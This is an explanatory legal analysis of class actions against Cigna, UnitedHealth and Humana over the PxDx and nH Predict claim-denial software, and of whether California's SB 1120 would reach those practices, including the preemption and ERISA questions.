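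Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley used the reports to question Humana's claim that it had reduced the burden of prior authorization since the Senate investigation. In their letter, which Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they noted that Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing had risen from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024. But the Senate report came out four months later, so the increase can't show what Humana did after it. The senators also asked each insurer to list its predictive tools and explain how it used them, which suggests that Congress still lacked this information in July 2026.

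### How the two systems differed

PxDx applied a fixed list, so anyone with the list and a claim's codes could work out how it would handle the claim. nH Predict estimated how long a patient would need care, and even a good estimate would be wrong for some patients. Because PxDx checked claims after treatment, the main risk to patients was an unexpected bill. nH Predict set a date during treatment, and patients who lost coverage on that date had to either pay to stay or leave before they were ready.

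Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening patients' files, which a regulator could detect from how quickly they signed. naviHealth's case managers spoke to patients, collected records and could argue for more time. A patient's file might therefore contain hours of human work even if payment ended on the day nH Predict had predicted. To find out whether the prediction drove the decision, a regulator would need to compare predicted and actual end dates across many patients and examine the targets that managers set for their staff.

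## What have the lawsuits established, and would SB 1120 reach these practices?

Patients have brought proposed class actions in federal court against all three insurers. They sued Cigna in California over PxDx, and UnitedHealth in Minnesota and Humana in Kentucky over nH Predict. By late summer 2026 none of the cases had come to trial.

In 2025 the judges ruled on the insurers' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If a claim "goes forward," the plaintiffs may try to prove it. Nearly everything about the software in the three rulings is still an allegation, although the Cigna judge made one finding based on evidence.

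### The nH Predict lawsuits

The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023 and is named for the estate of Gene Lokken, one of nine plaintiffs. All were UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage members or represent members. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. The order also notes that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". In a narrower 2023 statement, quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesperson said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" but helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need.

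Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement. He reasoned that patients who cannot pay for care during an appeal may go without it, and that a later payment cannot undo the harm. He also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that finishing the process was virtually impossible. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the last level.

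The second obstacle was preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. Medicare's standards for private plans override "any State law or regulation" on the same matters, except state laws on licensing and solvency. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground, including one under California's Unfair Competition Law and Insurance Code. Deciding them would have required him to judge what an insurer should cover or how it should reach its decisions, and federal rules already govern both.

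The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith went forward. UnitedHealthcare told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made coverage decisions. A court can, without applying Medicare's rules, compare that promise with what the company did.

The Humana case began in December 2023. The *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed the following April, names JoAnne Barrows and four other patients and accuses the company of using AI "in place of real doctors". Barrows's estate has since replaced her in the case. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) largely followed Tunheim's reasoning on the contract claims. It also let the plaintiffs pursue claims of fraud and unjust enrichment, the latter alleging that Humana unfairly kept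 money it had not earned. One sentence of the opinion calls the unjust enrichment claim preempted, but the court's reasoning and final order let it proceed. The court dismissed the other four claims, three of which the plaintiffs had conceded were preempted.

The Humana plaintiffs got this far largely because they framed the case around their premiums. They say they paid for an individual assessment by medical professionals and got one by software instead. Two of their claims cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for care. This approach helps them avoid preemption, but they could also win without showing that a single denial was wrong. A verdict against Humana might establish that it broke a promise about who makes decisions without settling whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

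Both cases are still in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

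On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The plaintiffs had objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company was raising a "filed-rate" defence more than a year late. This defence generally stops a court from awarding damages that would require it to question a price filed with a regulator. It could matter a good deal if the plaintiffs seek to recover premiums.

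The next major step in each case is class certification, in which a judge decides whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. In the UnitedHealth case, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the certification motion and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because the magistrate judge later asked the parties to propose extensions. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on class certification or on the merits. In the Humana case, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to file their motion and until 13 April 2027 for their final reply, so a ruling before next spring is unlikely.

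### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

In September 2026, social media posts presented as breaking news the claim that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate. Wendell Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, replied in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the lawsuit behind the claim was nearly three years old. The 90% figure comes from an allegation about appeals, not from a test of the software.

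The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that over 90% of claim denials and over 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal. The Humana plaintiffs allege that 90% of appeals succeed. They also allege that "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders appeal, according to a legal summary on JD Supra that quotes their complaint. No court has yet decided whether these figures are right.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, and patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. The other 20 would stand, and nobody outside the insurer would have reviewed the remaining 99,800. The 180 reversals are 90% of the appeals but only 0.18% of the denials. Based on these figures alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

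The 90% figure itself also warrants caution. If it counts appeals rather than patients, people who win repeatedly raise it. The Humana plaintiffs say that Sharon Merkley received seven denials of the same care within 30 days and kept winning her appeals, then received five more denials after another hospital stay. Appeals also don't directly measure nH Predict's error, which would require comparing its predicted lengths of stay with the care patients actually needed. A reversed denial shows that the insurer's decision did not survive review, but the program may or may not have caused the problem.

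A high reversal rate is still relevant to these lawsuits. If UnitedHealth knew that it lost nine in ten appeals and changed nothing, that would be some evidence that it didn't care whether its denials were correct. To estimate the real error rate, independent doctors could review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. The documents UnitedHealth has to produce might make such a review possible.

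### Is a doctor's quick signature enough?

The Cigna case is more useful for understanding SB 1120 because it involves the California statute that SB 1120 amended. Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued in July 2023. There were six plaintiffs by March 2025, when Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna had wrongly refused benefits, breached its duties under ERISA (the federal law on employee benefit plans), and violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

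Cigna argued that PxDx complied with the rules because its doctors approved or denied the claims. The plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Drozd held that Cigna was in effect reading this to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language.

He reached the same conclusion about California's older rule that only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional may deny a request on medical grounds. If Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, he reasoned, they could not oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. On the facts alleged, Cigna therefore broke California law as it stood before SB 1120. This suggests the older rule was stronger than its wording implies, since Cigna could not get the claim dismissed by pointing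 to its doctors' signatures. But Drozd has not found that the doctors worked at that speed, and his ruling does not bind other courts.

SB 1120 would make a similar case easier to argue. It expressly bars software from denying care and requires the professional to review and consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. It also requires a tool to use the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, as applicable, whereas PxDx compared a procedure code with a diagnosis code. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that would probably not help under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool".

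Cigna might have a better argument about timing, because the older rule refers to "requests for authorization" and PxDx handled bills for care that patients had already received. Drozd applied the rule to PxDx without discussing this difference. SB 1120's software provisions also cover reviews made after treatment, so the argument would be harder to make now. SB 1120 does not apply to the refusals in the lawsuit, which came before it took effect in 2025.

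A one-minute review would be a harder case than a 1.2-second one, because in a minute a doctor could open the file, read the main note and agree with the program. Neither Drozd's ruling nor SB 1120 sets a minimum time, and a minute might be enough for a vitamin D test but not for a complicated operation. A regulator would probably have to show from the records that the doctor had ignored something relevant.

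Patients may also struggle to prove that software handled their claims. Dr Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, said in a declaration submitted by the company that every PxDx denial generated a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, or two other plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. Drozd found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed the three patients' insurance claims, and he dismissed their legal claims about its use.

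A 2016 letter told Randall Rentsch that PxDx had processed his insurance claim, so Drozd ruled that he had waited too long to sue under California law. His claim for breach of duty under ERISA survived, because he may not have actually known about the alleged violation until he read ProPublica's article in 2023. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend the claims he had dismissed.

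SB 1120 does little to make it easier to prove that software played a role in a denial, because the denial notice does not have to mention software. AB 682, a 2025 California bill that would have required insurers to report denials made with AI, did not become law.

By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, another class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file for class certification by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. The depositions should at least show what Cigna's doctors did before they signed, something Cigna's public statements never explained.

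### Which patients can California protect?

SB 1120 probably does not protect people in Medicare Advantage, the patients at the centre of the nH Predict reports. None of the three rulings considered it, but Tunheim dismissed the California claim against UnitedHealth because federal rules already cover how insurers make Medicare Advantage decisions, and SB 1120 regulates the same thing. Michelle Freed's mother, whose UnitedHealth plan kept ending payment for her northern California nursing home, would probably have had to rely on federal law even if SB 1120 had been in force.

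California could argue that SB 1120 is part of the state's licensing system for health plans, since the Medicare Act exempts state licensing laws from preemption. This argument looks weak because the bill mostly governs how a plan makes decisions after it has a licence. The state could also argue that SB 1120 adds detail to the federal standards without contradicting them. The federal appeals court that covers Minnesota has left some room for state rules of that kind, and SB 1120 is more specific than the state laws Tunheim considered, which required only "reasonable standards". However, Tunheim also found that the federal rules were already fairly specific and that the plaintiffs had given no reason to think states traditionally controlled coverage decisions. California is in a different circuit, whose appeals court has read Medicare preemption broadly.

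Federal rules do give these patients some of the same protections. As Tunheim noted, a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes when it decides whether care is medically necessary. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services set that requirement in a 2023 rule that applied to coverage from January 2024. In guidance that February, the agency said insurers could use software to help predict a patient's length of stay but could not end payment based on the prediction alone. It proposed further safeguards for AI later that year but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

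SB 1120 would apply if an insurer used nH Predict for an ordinary commercial plan in California, but a violation would be harder to prove than with PxDx. nH Predict compares the patient's own condition and abilities with other people's, so the insurer could deny relying "solely" on group data. A physician also made the final decision. A regulator would need to show that the program had supplanted the physician's judgment. If the plaintiffs can prove their allegation that employees risked their jobs by departing from the program's predictions, that would be important evidence.

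Some employers buy insurance for their workers, and Drozd's ruling suggests that California's rules can reach those plans. ERISA generally overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but it exempts state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the older California rule qualified for this exemption because it applies specifically to insurers and changes what they can sell. Insurers can no longer offer Californians a lower premium in exchange for letting software or an unlicensed person decide what is medically necessary. The same reasoning should cover SB 1120's requirement for a human decision, although a court would have to consider the bill's other provisions separately.

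Other employers have self-funded plans, which means they pay their workers' medical bills themselves, often hiring a company such as Cigna to process the claims. ERISA forbids states from treating such a plan as an insurer, and in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990) the Supreme Court held that state insurance laws therefore do not apply to it. SB 1120 probably cannot protect these workers, even when the company processing their claims also sells insurance that the law covers in California. They can still sue under ERISA if their plan promised that a doctor would decide, as the plaintiffs in the Cigna case say theirs did.
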